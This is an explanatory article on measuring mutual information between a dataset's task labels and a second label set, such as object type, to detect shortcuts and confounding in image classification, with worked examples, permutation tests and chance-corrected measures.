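# Using mutual information between label sets to find shortcuts in image datasets

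## Shortcuts, confounded datasets and second label sets

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "wood" or "metal". Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, then score it on labelled pictures it has not seen. Many datasets have a second set of labels for the same pictures. For example, one set may record the material and the other the object. If the two sets are strongly associated, a classifier can score well on material by recognising objects, and nobody can tell from the score whether it can recognise materials. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how strongly two sets of labels are associated. Researchers can compute it from the labels alone, before training any model.

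A *label set*, or *labeling*, assigns one label to each image in a dataset. The *task label*, Y, is the label a model has to predict. An *attribute label*, A, is a second label on the same images, one the model does not have to predict. *Object type*, the kind of thing an image shows (a chair, a pan), is an attribute label when the task is to predict something else.

### Stars and moons

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell to chance when position was no longer linked to class, because it had learned where the stars and moons appeared and little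 or nothing about their shapes.

A rule like that is a *shortcut*: it predicts the task label in this dataset but fails when the dataset's accidental regularities change. Ordinary testing could not have exposed it, because developers usually shuffle all their images and set a random part aside as the test set. The training and test images then come from the same source (the test set is independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.) and share the same regularities. Geirhos and colleagues list at least three rules that solve the star-and-moon problem: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the position. All three give the right answers on both the training and test images, so the test score can't be used to distinguish between them. That requires pictures on which the rules give different answers, such as pictures with randomised sizes, where counting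 pixels no longer works.

The problem is general. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if, even with the training data and model design fixed, it can produce many distinct solutions that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The problem also occurs outside toy datasets. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

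### Where the dependence comes from

A model can learn a shortcut only if its dataset contains one. A *confounded dataset* is one in which the task label is statistically dependent on an attribute the task is not about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, traces this dependence to two origins, using the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds by the look of the bird. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the link between background and label exists in the world itself, and the survey calls it world-induced. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, the link comes from how the images were gathered, and the survey calls it sampling-induced. Better collection removes the link with the signature, but even a perfectly representative sample of bird photographs would still be confounded by the background.

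In causal inference, "confounder" has the stricter meaning of a common cause of two things. In the bird example, the confounder in this sense is the bird's own characteristics, which determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to, not the water in the background. The survey recommends keeping the word for this causal use, but plenty of machine-learning research uses it more loosely. For example, *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition* (Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues, 2020) treats "correlated" and "confounded" training data as the same thing. The term "confounded dataset" follows the looser usage and implies nothing about causation.

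Dependence on an attribute is not always a defect. In *Material Recognition from Local Appearance in Global Context*, Schwartz and Nishino (2016) want a material recogniser to use information about objects, because a cup is likely to be glass, plastic or ceramic. They train a network on small patches of surface, so that it has to learn what materials look like, and then add separate predictions of the object and the place, which improves accuracy. They object to the common practice of training on large patches, which mix object and material so that nobody can tell which the network is using. This distinction seems right, because objects are legitimate evidence about materials, but a score that depends on them is poor evidence that a model can recognise materials by their appearance.

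### Why object type is a common confounder

A photograph of wood has to show a wooden object, and some kinds of object are made of wood far more often than others. Emotions, actions and physical states raise the same difficulty, since pictures of them are mostly pictures of objects too.

Panda, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Contemplating Visual Emotions*, tested a network on a photograph of a New Orleans theme park closed since Hurricane Katrina. Nine out of ten students in their laboratory recognised the emotion as sadness. The network, trained on what was then the largest dataset of emotional images, predicted "amusement/joy" with 99.9% confidence. The amusement category in that dataset was full of amusement parks, and the dataset had no photographs of sad ones.

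In action datasets, the object often predicts the verb. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, studied two video datasets whose clips are each labelled with a verb and an object. One contains 12.8% of the verb-object pairs possible with its vocabulary, and the other contains 7.5%. Some of the missing pairs make no sense, such as peeling a drawer, but the gaps still let a model use the object to narrow the verb to a short list without using any movement.

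Objects also tend to be easy to see. *Detecting Object States vs Detecting Objects* (2021) points out that books, bottles, boxes and drawers can all be "open" while looking nothing like one another, whereas an open bottle may differ from a closed one only by a slightly lifted cap. Ahn and colleagues tested the difference in difficulty directly by training a network from scratch to predict both verbs and objects, using ten of each for which all 100 pairs had examples. The network learned the objects substantially faster. They used video, where one frame is often enough to recognize the object but recognizing the verb takes several, so the gap could well be smaller for materials in still photographs.

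Measuring how much object type reveals about the task label requires object labels for the same images, which some datasets include. *EmoSet* (2023) describes 118,102 images that people labelled with one of eight emotions, along with attributes that include 600 object classes, 365 scene types and 400 human actions. Clevr-4, a set of computer-generated scenes, has labels for texture, shape, colour and count that were designed to be statistically independent. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023) reports approximately no mutual information between these four labelings, so knowing that a scene contains teapots barely helps in guessing their colour. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) reports an average of 0.0007 on a version of the measure that gives about 0 to labelings related only by chance.

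### Four hundred photographs

Suppose someone wants a model that tells wood from metal and collects 400 photographs, 200 of each. They show 100 chairs, 100 tables, 100 pans and 100 forks. Of the chairs and tables, 90% are wood; of the pans and forks, 90% are metal. A *contingency table* counts the images for each pair of task label and attribute label:

| Object type | Wood | Metal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
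| Chair | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Table | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Pan | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Fork | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Each label set looks balanced in the totals, but the photographs are spread unevenly across the cells of the table. If material and object type were independent, each of the eight cells would hold 50 photographs.

The check on this dataset amounts to a guessing game. Someone draws one of the photographs, keeps it face down and asks for the material. With nothing to go on, the best available guess is right half the time. If the player learns the object type first, the rule "wood for chairs and tables, metal for pans and forks" is right for 360 photographs out of 400, or 90%. Mutual information puts the value of that hint into bits: it is the average amount by which knowing the object type reduces uncertainty about the material. Nobody has to turn over a photograph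 to work it out, because the counts in the table are enough. (Mutual information also has another use in research on shortcuts: Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, estimate it between images and a network's internal representation of them, which is a different quantity from mutual information between two label sets.)

Suppose one model recognises objects perfectly and applies the rule above, without using the material's appearance. A second model recognises wood and metal by their surfaces and makes a mistake on one photograph in ten, whatever the object. On 80 photographs held out at random, both should score about 90%. But about eight of the 80 will be exceptions, such as metal chairs and wooden forks. The first model gets all of these wrong, and the second gets about seven right. So a test set from the same source can separate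 the two models if it contains some exceptions, unlike the star-and-moon test pictures, and if someone has the object labels needed to find them.

Researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the worst cell of such a table. It is zero for the object-based model in the example. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, measured it for 194 publicly available models that match images to text descriptions. In one of their benchmarks, models classify cars as urban or country types while the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, vary. Larger models tended to do better on ordinary image recognition (a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy), but size was almost uncorrelated with worst-group accuracy on the car benchmark (0.05). Three models with 83% to 85%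 accuracy on ordinary image recognition had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on the car benchmark.

Training data mattered more. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst cell, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Those averages mix different model designs, but comparisons that held the design fixed also favored the filtered collection. Bigger models therefore seem unlikely to remove the need to examine the data.

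### Shared objects

The 40 exceptions in the running example exist because chairs, tables, pans and forks are all *shared objects*, meaning object types or individual objects that appear under more than one task label. An individual object can be shared when its label changes over time, as when someone photographs the same drawer open and then closed. This makes an especially clean comparison because almost nothing differs between the two pictures except the drawer's state.

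Without the exceptions, the remaining 360 photographs show only wooden chairs and tables and only metal pans and forks. Recognising the material and recognising the object then lead to the same answer on every photograph, so nothing in the dataset can show which of the two explains a model's success. Breaking the score down by cell no longer helps, because the cells that would distinguish the two explanations are empty, and they would stay empty even with ten times as many photographs that follow the same pattern.

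In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built datasets of this kind to test which cues networks learn. They imagine images that vary in, say, colour and shape as a grid, with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. Labelling the images by row makes the task colour recognition, and labelling them by column makes it shape recognition. The two labelings coincide on the diagonal. The researchers trained networks only on diagonal images, where colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, so the training labels did not favour colour. They then tested the networks on the full range of combinations. All three network designs relied on colour, with accuracy near 100% when colour defined the right answer. When any other cue defined it, two of the three dropped to 33.3%, which is chance for three classes.

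Ahn and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real videos. They chose four verbs and four objects and paired each verb with its own object, using 40 training clips per pair. On clips with new pairings, the model still recognised the objects well, but its accuracy on verbs fell below the 25% that random guessing would achieve. This is expected if the model infers the verb from the object, because each object had appeared in training with a different verb. A network trained from scratch showed the same pattern, so earlier training was not the cause.

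*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, states that when the training set is purely diagonal, meaning the unwanted attribute always matches the label, the problem can't be solved without some knowledge of the task the model will face in use. Sometimes a little knowledge is enough. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a method that trains several classifiers at once, requiring them all to fit the training labels but differ as much as possible on other inputs. It then uses a few labelled examples from the intended setting to choose among them. In experiments on purely diagonal training sets, the method did better with four of these examples than two other methods did with 128.

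In real datasets, some objects can appear in both of two states while others appear in only one. *Human Hands as Probes for Interactive Object Understanding* (2021) gives a contingency table of objects and their states in kitchen videos. Drawers are open in 1,479 images and closed in 315, and bottles are open in 286 and closed in 358. Every object with an open or closed label occurs in both states, and knowing the object type barely helps predict which one. Always guessing "open" is right for 73% of these images, and guessing each object's more common state is right for 74%. Among foods labelled raw or cooked, eggs divide almost evenly, with 210 raw and 204 cooked, but the table lists 399 raw carrots and no cooked ones. On carrots, a model that recognises rawness would therefore get the same score as one that only recognises carrots.

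## Computing mutual information from two label sets

Mutual information is the difference between two entropies, both computed from the counts in the contingency table. The wood-and-metal photographs are again the example.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of a label set measures how uncertain the label of a randomly drawn image is. If p(y) is the share of images with task label y, then

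H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the task labels. Half of the 400 photographs show wood and half show metal, so H(Y) = −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If 90% of them showed wood, the entropy would be only 0.469 bits, because "wood" would usually be right.

*Conditional entropy*, H(Y|A), is the uncertainty about the task label that remains, on average, for someone who knows the attribute label. To get it, compute the entropy separately within each object type a, then average the results, weighting each type by its share of the images:

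H(Y|A) = Σ p(a) H(Y|A=a).

Of the 100 chairs, 90 are wood and 10 are metal, so the entropy among chairs is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. Tables, pans and forks are also split 90 to 10, so the average entropy is also 0.469 bits.

Mutual information is the difference:

I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

*Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) explains mutual information as a saving in communication. Sending someone the materials of all 400 photographs takes about 400 bits, but only about 188 if the receiver already has the list of object types. The mutual information is the saving of about 212 bits, or 0.531 bits per photograph.

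The result is the same in the other direction. Four equally common object types have an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the material reduces this to 1.469, again a difference of 0.531. Mutual information is zero when the two label sets are independent, and it can't exceed the smaller of their entropies. Without the 40 exceptions (the metal chairs, wooden forks and so on), object type determines the material, H(Y|A) is zero, and mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give the answer in nats, where one bit is 0.693 nats.

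### Accuracy from object type alone

The object-based rule guesses each type's most common task label. On any dataset, its accuracy comes from the largest cell for each type:

accuracy = (sum over object types of the largest cell) / (number of images) = (90 + 90 + 90 + 90) / 400 = 90%.

The accuracy of guessing the most common label for each object type is easier to explain than a number of bits, and it can be compared directly with a trained model's accuracy. But knowing the type raises this accuracy only if the most common label differs between types. Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of cups and 500 of plates, and the task is to spot the cracked ones. Five cups (1%) and 95 plates (19%) are cracked, or 10% of all the objects. Always guessing "intact" is right 90% of the time, and knowing the object type doesn't improve on this, since most plates are intact too. Yet a plate is 19 times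 as likely to be cracked as a cup, and the mutual information is 0.469 − 0.391 = 0.078 bits.

A model could exploit that difference by ranking all plates above all cups as more likely to show a crack. A random cracked item would then outrank a random intact one 75% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for an uninformative ranking. The difference also matters during training, because classifiers usually learn by minimising log loss, which penalises a model by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. The lowest possible average log loss is H(Y) without any information about the image and H(Y|A) from object type alone. Mutual information is H(Y) minus H(Y|A), so it measures how much object type can reduce the loss. Training can therefore reward a model for using object type even when its accuracy stays the same.

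When the task has two equally common labels, mutual information sets lower and upper limits on the best accuracy a classifier can reach. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) rely on these limits to use mutual information as a stand-in for that accuracy in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If the mutual information is I bits, the best accuracy is at least (1 + I)/2 and at most q, where q is between 50% and 100% and a split of q to 1 − q has an entropy of 1 − I bits. For 0.531 bits, the limits are 77% and 90%.

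The wood-and-metal photographs are at the upper limit because object type is equally informative about all of them. An attribute that identified the material with certainty in 53% of the photographs and gave no information about the rest would have the same mutual information, but would allow an accuracy of only 77%. The limits do not apply to classes of unequal size. For the cups and plates, the same formula would give a maximum of 66%, although always guessing "intact" already achieves 90%. It makes sense to report both mutual information and accuracy, along with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

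### Which entropy to divide by

Half a bit of mutual information is half of the uncertainty in a balanced two-way task, but only a sixth of the uncertainty in a task with eight equally common labels. Researchers therefore often divide mutual information by an entropy to get a number between 0 and 1. They can use any of several entropies, and their choice can change the conclusion.

| Dataset | MI (bits) | Divided by H(Y) | Divided by smaller entropy | Divided by mean entropy |
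|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and metal, 400 photographs | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Same, without the 40 exceptions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Same, without exceptions, each object type split into two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Eight emotions, four always indoors and four always outdoors | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Dividing the mutual information by H(Y) gives the fraction of the uncertainty about the task label that knowing the attribute removes. This is the relevant fraction when a model might use the attribute to predict the task label.

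Dividing by the smaller entropy shows how close the higher-entropy label set comes to fully determining the lower-entropy one. In the last row, the emotion determines whether the picture was taken indoors, so the score is 1. But a model given only "indoors" would still have four emotions to choose from and would be right a quarter of the time.

Dividing the mutual information by the mean entropy of the two label sets measures how similarly they group the images. The score reaches 1 only if each label determines the other, so it is a poor measure of confounding. In the second row, the object type determines the material in every photograph, but the score is only 0.67. Splitting each object type in two, such as chairs into kitchen chairs and office chairs, lowers the score to 0.50, although the dataset is as confounded as before.

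Jerdee and colleagues argue for dividing by the entropy of the reference labeling alone. They study algorithms that sort the members of a network into communities. Researchers score these algorithms by comparing each one's labeling with a known correct one. In their view, dividing should only put the scores on a convenient scale, without changing which candidate labeling scores highest. Dividing by the mean entropy can reverse the order because the mean depends on the candidate as well as the reference. They show that dividing by the reference's entropy is the only way to give a perfect match a score of 1 while always preserving the undivided measure's order.

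The same argument applies to shortcuts, with the task label as the reference and the attributes as the candidates. Suppose half of the wood-and-metal photographs were taken indoors and half outdoors, and that this background label matches the material 85% of the time. Its mutual information with the material is 0.39 bits, less than the 0.53 bits for object type. But background has an entropy of only 1 bit, compared with 2 for object type, so dividing each value by the mean of the attribute's and the material's entropies gives 0.39 for background and 0.35 for object type. Someone who used these normalized scores to decide which attribute to deal with first would start with background, even though it is less informative about the material.

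Dividing by H(Y), the reference entropy, has a weakness. Plain mutual information tends to be too high when the candidate has many groups, and it reaches its maximum when every object has its own group, although that labeling is useless. File names, for example, would "determine" the material of every photograph in this way. Dividing by the mean entropy penalises such candidates, but dividing by the reference entropy does not. In tests on artificial networks, Jerdee and colleagues found that dividing plain mutual information by the reference entropy therefore gave a measure even more biased than the usual mean-entropy version towards an algorithm that found far too many communities. They keep the reference entropy as the divisor and correct the mutual information itself. Attribute labels with hundreds of object types also need some such correction for chance.

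### Finding the cells responsible

One number for a whole dataset doesn't tell anyone which photographs to add or remove. But mutual information is an average, and its parts can be inspected separately. The *pointwise mutual information* of a cell compares the share of images in it with the share expected if the two label sets were independent:

pointwise MI = log₂ [ p(y,a) / (p(y) p(a)) ].

Wooden chairs make up 22.5% of the photographs, and independence would predict 12.5%, so their value is log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits. Metal chairs make up 2.5% instead of 12.5%, so their value is log₂ 0.2 = −2.32 bits. Multiplying each cell's value by its share of the photographs and adding up all eight gives 0.531 bits again. The four large cells contribute 0.763 bits in total, and the four small ones subtract 0.232.

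A very small cell can have a high pointwise value by accident. If the dataset contained a single photograph of a violin, and the violin was wooden, that cell would have a pointwise value of about 1 bit, higher than that of the wooden chairs. Weighting by the cell's share corrects for this. An empty cell has a pointwise value of minus infinity, but by convention it adds nothing to the total. So the cells that matter most for telling a shortcut from real recognition, such as the missing cooked carrots in the kitchen videos, never appear in a list of the largest contributions. Finding them requires searching the contingency table for zeros.

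Adding up the cells for one object type shows how informative that type is. Rong and colleagues use a version of this in a proof, where each attribute value contributes p(a) [H(Y) − H(Y|A=a)]. In the running example, each of the four object types contributes 0.133 bits. For the cracked crockery, the bracketed term is 0.388 for cups and −0.232 for plates. The negative value is correct but confusing. It means that learning an item is a plate makes us less certain whether it is cracked, because 19% is closer to an even split than 10% is. We can instead sum p(y|a) log₂ [p(y|a)/p(y)] over the task labels, which measures how far the mix of labels within a type departs from the overall mix and is never negative. This gives 0.103 for cups and 0.053 for plates. Both versions average to 0.078 across the two types.

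The same sum can run over the object types for a single task label, which gives a per-class value. Suppose a dataset has eight equally common emotions. Every "amusement" picture shows an amusement park, no other picture does, and the remaining objects are unrelated to the remaining emotions. Mutual information is 0.54 bits out of a possible 3, or 18%, which may not look alarming. But the per-class value is 3 bits for amusement, because an amusement park fully identifies that label, and 0.19 bits for each of the other seven emotions.

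### Predicting transfer from two label sets

Researchers have also compared two label sets on the same images for transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task is reused for another. To predict how well this would work without training anything, Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, used the conditional entropy of the second task's labels given the first task's labels. The calculation takes two passes through the labels, and it took less than a second on an ordinary processor even when the first task had more than 10,000 different labels.

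They consider a network trained to predict A. Developers freeze everything except its last layer, which they replace with a new classifier trained to predict Y. In terms of average log loss on the training images, their theorem is

loss on Y ≤ loss on A + H(Y|A).

The proof constructs a classifier that achieves this. In an example where A is object type and Y is material, the original network gives each photograph a probability for every object type, say 80% chair and 20% pan. If 90% of chairs and 10% of pans are wooden, the constructed classifier gives wood a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Because this sum includes a term for the true object type, the probability given to the correct material is at least the probability given to the true type multiplied by the share of that type with the correct material. Taking negative logarithms and averaging over the photographs shows that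 the constructed classifier's loss is at most the original network's loss on A plus H(Y|A). The new classifier must do at least as well as the constructed one, provided that training can choose the constructed one.

The constructed classifier is the object-based shortcut. It recognises the object and then looks up the material in the contingency table. If a network recognises objects perfectly, the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 0.469 bits per photograph on material, compared with 1 bit for random guessing, even if the network has learned nothing about what wood looks like. This is useful to a developer who wants to reuse an object recogniser, but it also means that a loss this low does not show that a model has learned to recognise materials.

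Tran and colleagues tested the prediction on 437 yes-or-no attributes from three datasets: 40 of faces, 85 of animals and 312 of birds. For each attribute, they trained a network, froze it and fitted linear classifiers for the other attributes in the same dataset. They then correlated the conditional entropy with the error on test images. The correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.94 for faces, depending on the starting attribute, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for animals.

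They also reused a face-recognition network to predict the 40 face attributes. Here A is the person's identity. The table converts their entropies to bits and adds the share of H(Y) that knowing identity removes. The last two columns compare the reused network with one trained for each attribute.

| Attribute | H(Y) | H(Y given identity) | Share removed | Accuracy, reused network | Accuracy, dedicated network |
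|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.98 | 0.02 | 97% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Bald | 0.15 | 0.04 | 76% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Attractive | 1.00 | 0.52 | 48% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Pale skin | 0.26 | 0.18 | 31% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| Smiling | 1.00 | 0.75 | 25% | 90.9% | 93.3% |

The pattern makes sense because people's sex mostly stays the same from one photograph to the next, but their smile doesn't. Some of the 25% for smiling is due to chance, because the dataset has only about 20 photographs per person. The table also shows why conditional entropy doesn't measure dependence. It is much lower for pale skin than for "attractive", but identity removes a smaller share of the uncertainty about pale skin. The conditional entropy for pale skin is low mainly because few people in the dataset have that label, so there is little uncertainty even without knowing identity. For these five attributes, the reused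 network's performance relative to the dedicated one follows the share removed, not the conditional entropy. The match isn't perfect across all 40 attributes. For example, identity removes 39% of the uncertainty about wavy hair, yet the reused network does 4.2 percentage points worse than the dedicated one.

Tran and colleagues found that H(Y) alone, which requires no second label set, also correlates with the error of networks trained from scratch. An attribute with the same label on most images is easy to predict and has low conditional entropy whatever the starting task. Some of the correlation between conditional entropy and error would therefore appear even if the two label sets were independent, so its size doesn't measure how strongly their dependence affects error.

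Later methods dropped the requirement that both label sets describe the same images. *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) runs the first network on the second dataset and uses its predicted probabilities in place of the missing labels. It reports correlations with transfer accuracy up to 30% better than the best competing method when transferring between two standard image datasets. *OTCE* (2021) matches images across the two datasets before computing a conditional entropy, and reports an average improvement of 21%.

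Conditional entropy has done less well in broader comparisons. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, compared 23 measures in more than 42,000 experiments and found none that worked well in every setting. When both the images and the task changed, conditional entropy had an average rank correlation of 0.59 with final accuracy, against 0.67 for the best existing measure. When only the task changed, conditional entropy was among the best measures. When only the network design changed, its correlation with the benefit of transfer was negative on 11 of 12 datasets. Most of these tests moved between datasets with different images, a setting Tran and colleagues did not design the measure for.

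*Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer measures, including LEEP, on medical images. The measures' rankings of models had low agreement with the real ranking and changed when the dataset changed slightly. The theorem still guarantees that a good object recogniser can achieve a low loss on a confounded material task, but these results are a reason not to use a label-based score to predict how a particular network will perform.

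## Calibrating against shuffled labels

In the 400 photographs, object type and material share 0.531 bits of mutual information. Judging that number requires knowing what the same calculation would give if material were unrelated to object type. For these photographs it would give about 0.005 bits, but a dataset of the same size with many object types can reach half a bit by chance.

### Why unrelated labels score above zero

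A *shuffled labeling* randomly reassigns the 400 material labels to the photographs. It still has 200 wood labels and 200 metal ones, but they are assigned without regard to the objects. Mutual information is zero only if every cell of the contingency table holds exactly the number that independence predicts, which is 50 here. That happens in about one shuffle in a thousand. A more typical shuffle might produce 56 wooden chairs, 47 wooden tables, 46 wooden pans and 51 wooden forks, which gives 0.0045 bits. Because mutual information can't be negative, these chance differences don't cancel out across shuffles, and the average is above zero.

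With r object types, c task labels and N images, the average is approximately

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

The formula comes from a standard statistical test, the G-test. Multiplying mutual information in bits by 2N ln 2 gives the G statistic, which measures how far a contingency table departs from independence. If the labels are independent and the cells are reasonably full, G roughly follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can vary freely given the row and column totals. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so dividing (r − 1)(c − 1) by 2N ln 2 gives the approximate average mutual information between independent labels.

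The running example has 3 degrees of freedom, and 2N ln 2 is 554.5, so the average mutual information for shuffled labels is 3/554.5 = 0.0054 bits. A chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is below 7.81 in 95% of cases, so the 95% cutoff is 7.81/554.5 = 0.014 bits. The real labels score almost 40 times that cutoff.

A dependence can exceed the cutoff without being important. With 40,000 photographs, the cutoff would be only 0.00014 bits. If 51% of the chairs and tables and 49% of the pans and forks were wooden, mutual information would be twice the cutoff, but guessing the material from the object type would be right only 51% of the time.

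The formula also fails when each object type has few images. Suppose the 400 photographs show 200 object types, with two photographs of each. After a shuffle, the two photographs of a given type have the same material label about half the time, and the type then determines the label. Otherwise one is labeled wood and the other metal, and knowing the type doesn't help predict the material label. Mutual information therefore averages about 0.5 bits, but the formula gives 0.36.

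| Object types | Photographs of each | Formula (bits) | Actual average over shuffles (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The chi-square cutoff for 200 types is 0.42 bits, and nearly every shuffled labeling exceeds it. Anyone relying on this cutoff would find "significant" confounding in almost any dataset of this shape, even one with no confounding.

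Dividing mutual information by an entropy doesn't remove its bias toward label sets with more classes. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2009) compared random groupings of data points with a fixed "true" grouping, 10,000 times for each number of groups. The average normalized score rose steadily with the number of groups, most visibly when there were few points per group. A random grouping into seven was therefore more likely than not to score higher than a random grouping into three. In the same way, a label set with 600 object classes will tend to look more confounded than one with ten scene types, even if neither is related to the task.

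### The permutation test

A computer can do the shuffling directly, which avoids the chi-square approximation. The procedure is called a permutation test:

1. Compute the mutual information between the real task labels and the attribute labels.
2. Shuffle the task labels among the images and leave the attribute labels where they are. All the row and column totals stay the same.
3. Compute the mutual information again.
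4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. This is the p-value.

The chance level is the average score over the shuffles, and the cutoff is the value that 95% of them fall below. For the wood-and-metal photographs, no shuffle will come near 0.531 bits, so the p-value will be 1/1000, the smallest that 999 shuffles can give. For the 200 types with two photographs each, the cutoff is about 0.56 bits, so a real score of 0.53 would be unremarkable.

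The p-value only indicates whether chance could explain the score. Reporting the real score next to the chance level is more informative, since a dataset that scores 0.53 against a chance level of 0.005 is very different from one that scores 0.53 against a chance level of 0.50.

### Adjusted mutual information

*Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) combines the score and the chance level in one number. Write E for the average mutual information over all possible shuffles. Then

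AMI = (I(Y;A) − E) / (H − E),

where H is an upper limit on the mutual information. AMI is 1 when the mutual information reaches that limit, averages 0 for shuffled labels, and can be slightly negative. Researchers have used several entropies for H, and the reasons for preferring H(Y) in a check for shortcuts apply here too.

Nobody has to try every shuffle to find E. Vinh and colleagues derived an exact formula in their 2009 paper, and Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010) followed it with a longer study of the different measures and their properties. Shuffling leaves both sets of totals alone, so the only thing that varies is how many images land in each cell. For a cell whose task label has n_y images and whose object type has n_a, the probability that it receives exactly n of them is

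P(n) = C(n_a, n) · C(N − n_a, n_y − n) / C(N, n_y),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chance of drawing n red balls from an urn without putting any back. Each possible count contributes a known amount to the mutual information, so

E = Σ_y Σ_a Σ_n P(n) · (n/N) · log₂ [ N n / (n_y n_a) ].

The outer sums run over the cells of the table, and the inner one runs over the counts each cell could hold. Working cell by cell takes much less computation than generating every table by permutation, which *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) puts on the order of N!, the number of ways to arrange N images. According to *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017), the exact calculation takes time proportional to the number of images multiplied by the number of groups in the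 finer label set. For datasets where even this is too slow, *FastAMI* (2023) estimates the adjustment by random sampling.

With H(Y) as the limit, the wood-and-metal photographs have an AMI of (0.531 − 0.005)/(1 − 0.005) = 0.53, so the adjustment barely changes the result. It matters much more for the 200 types with two photographs each. The typical score there falls from 0.50 to 0 if material is unrelated to type, and the score is 1 if the two photographs of each type always share a material. Many programs and papers instead use the mean of the two entropies as the limit, which would give the dataset with matching pairs a score of only 0.13.

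### Reduced mutual information

*Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (Newman, Cantwell and Young, 2019) corrects the calculation of how many bits are saved when sending the materials to someone who already has the object types. The usual calculation assumes that this person also has the contingency table, which shows how many objects of each type are made of each material, for instance that 90 of the 100 chairs are wooden. It therefore leaves out the bits needed to send that table.

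Their *reduced mutual information* subtracts the cost:

M = I(Y;A) − (1/N) log₂ Ω,

where Ω is the number of tables of non-negative whole numbers with the same row and column totals. There are 686,901 ways to fill in the wood-and-metal table without changing its totals, so it takes 19.4 bits to specify one of them. With exact counts in place of entropies, the materials take 395.4 bits to send on their own. For someone who has the object types, they take 175.9 bits plus 19.4 for the table. The saving is 200 bits, or 0.50 per photograph, compared with 0.53 before the correction.

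The table takes more bits to describe as the number of groups grows. If every photograph is its own group, as with file names, the table contains the complete list of materials, so the reduced mutual information is exactly zero. Newman and colleagues also tried the measure on 178 Italian wines made from three kinds of grape. A standard algorithm sorted the wines by their chemistry, first into three groups and then into six. The three groups matched the grapes for all but five wines. Plain mutual information was higher for the six groups (1.409 bits against 1.380), while the reduced version was higher for the three (1.266 against 1.202).

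Reduced mutual information can be negative when describing the contingency table takes more bits than knowing the object types saves. Newman and colleagues take a negative value to mean that there are no correlations strong enough to be useful. This is a different criterion from statistical significance. Suppose 58% of chairs and tables were wooden, and 42% of pans and forks. Mutual information would be 0.019 bits, which is above the 95% cutoff of 0.014, but the reduced version would be slightly below zero. The permutation test would detect a real dependence, but it would be too weak to count as useful under the reduced measure.

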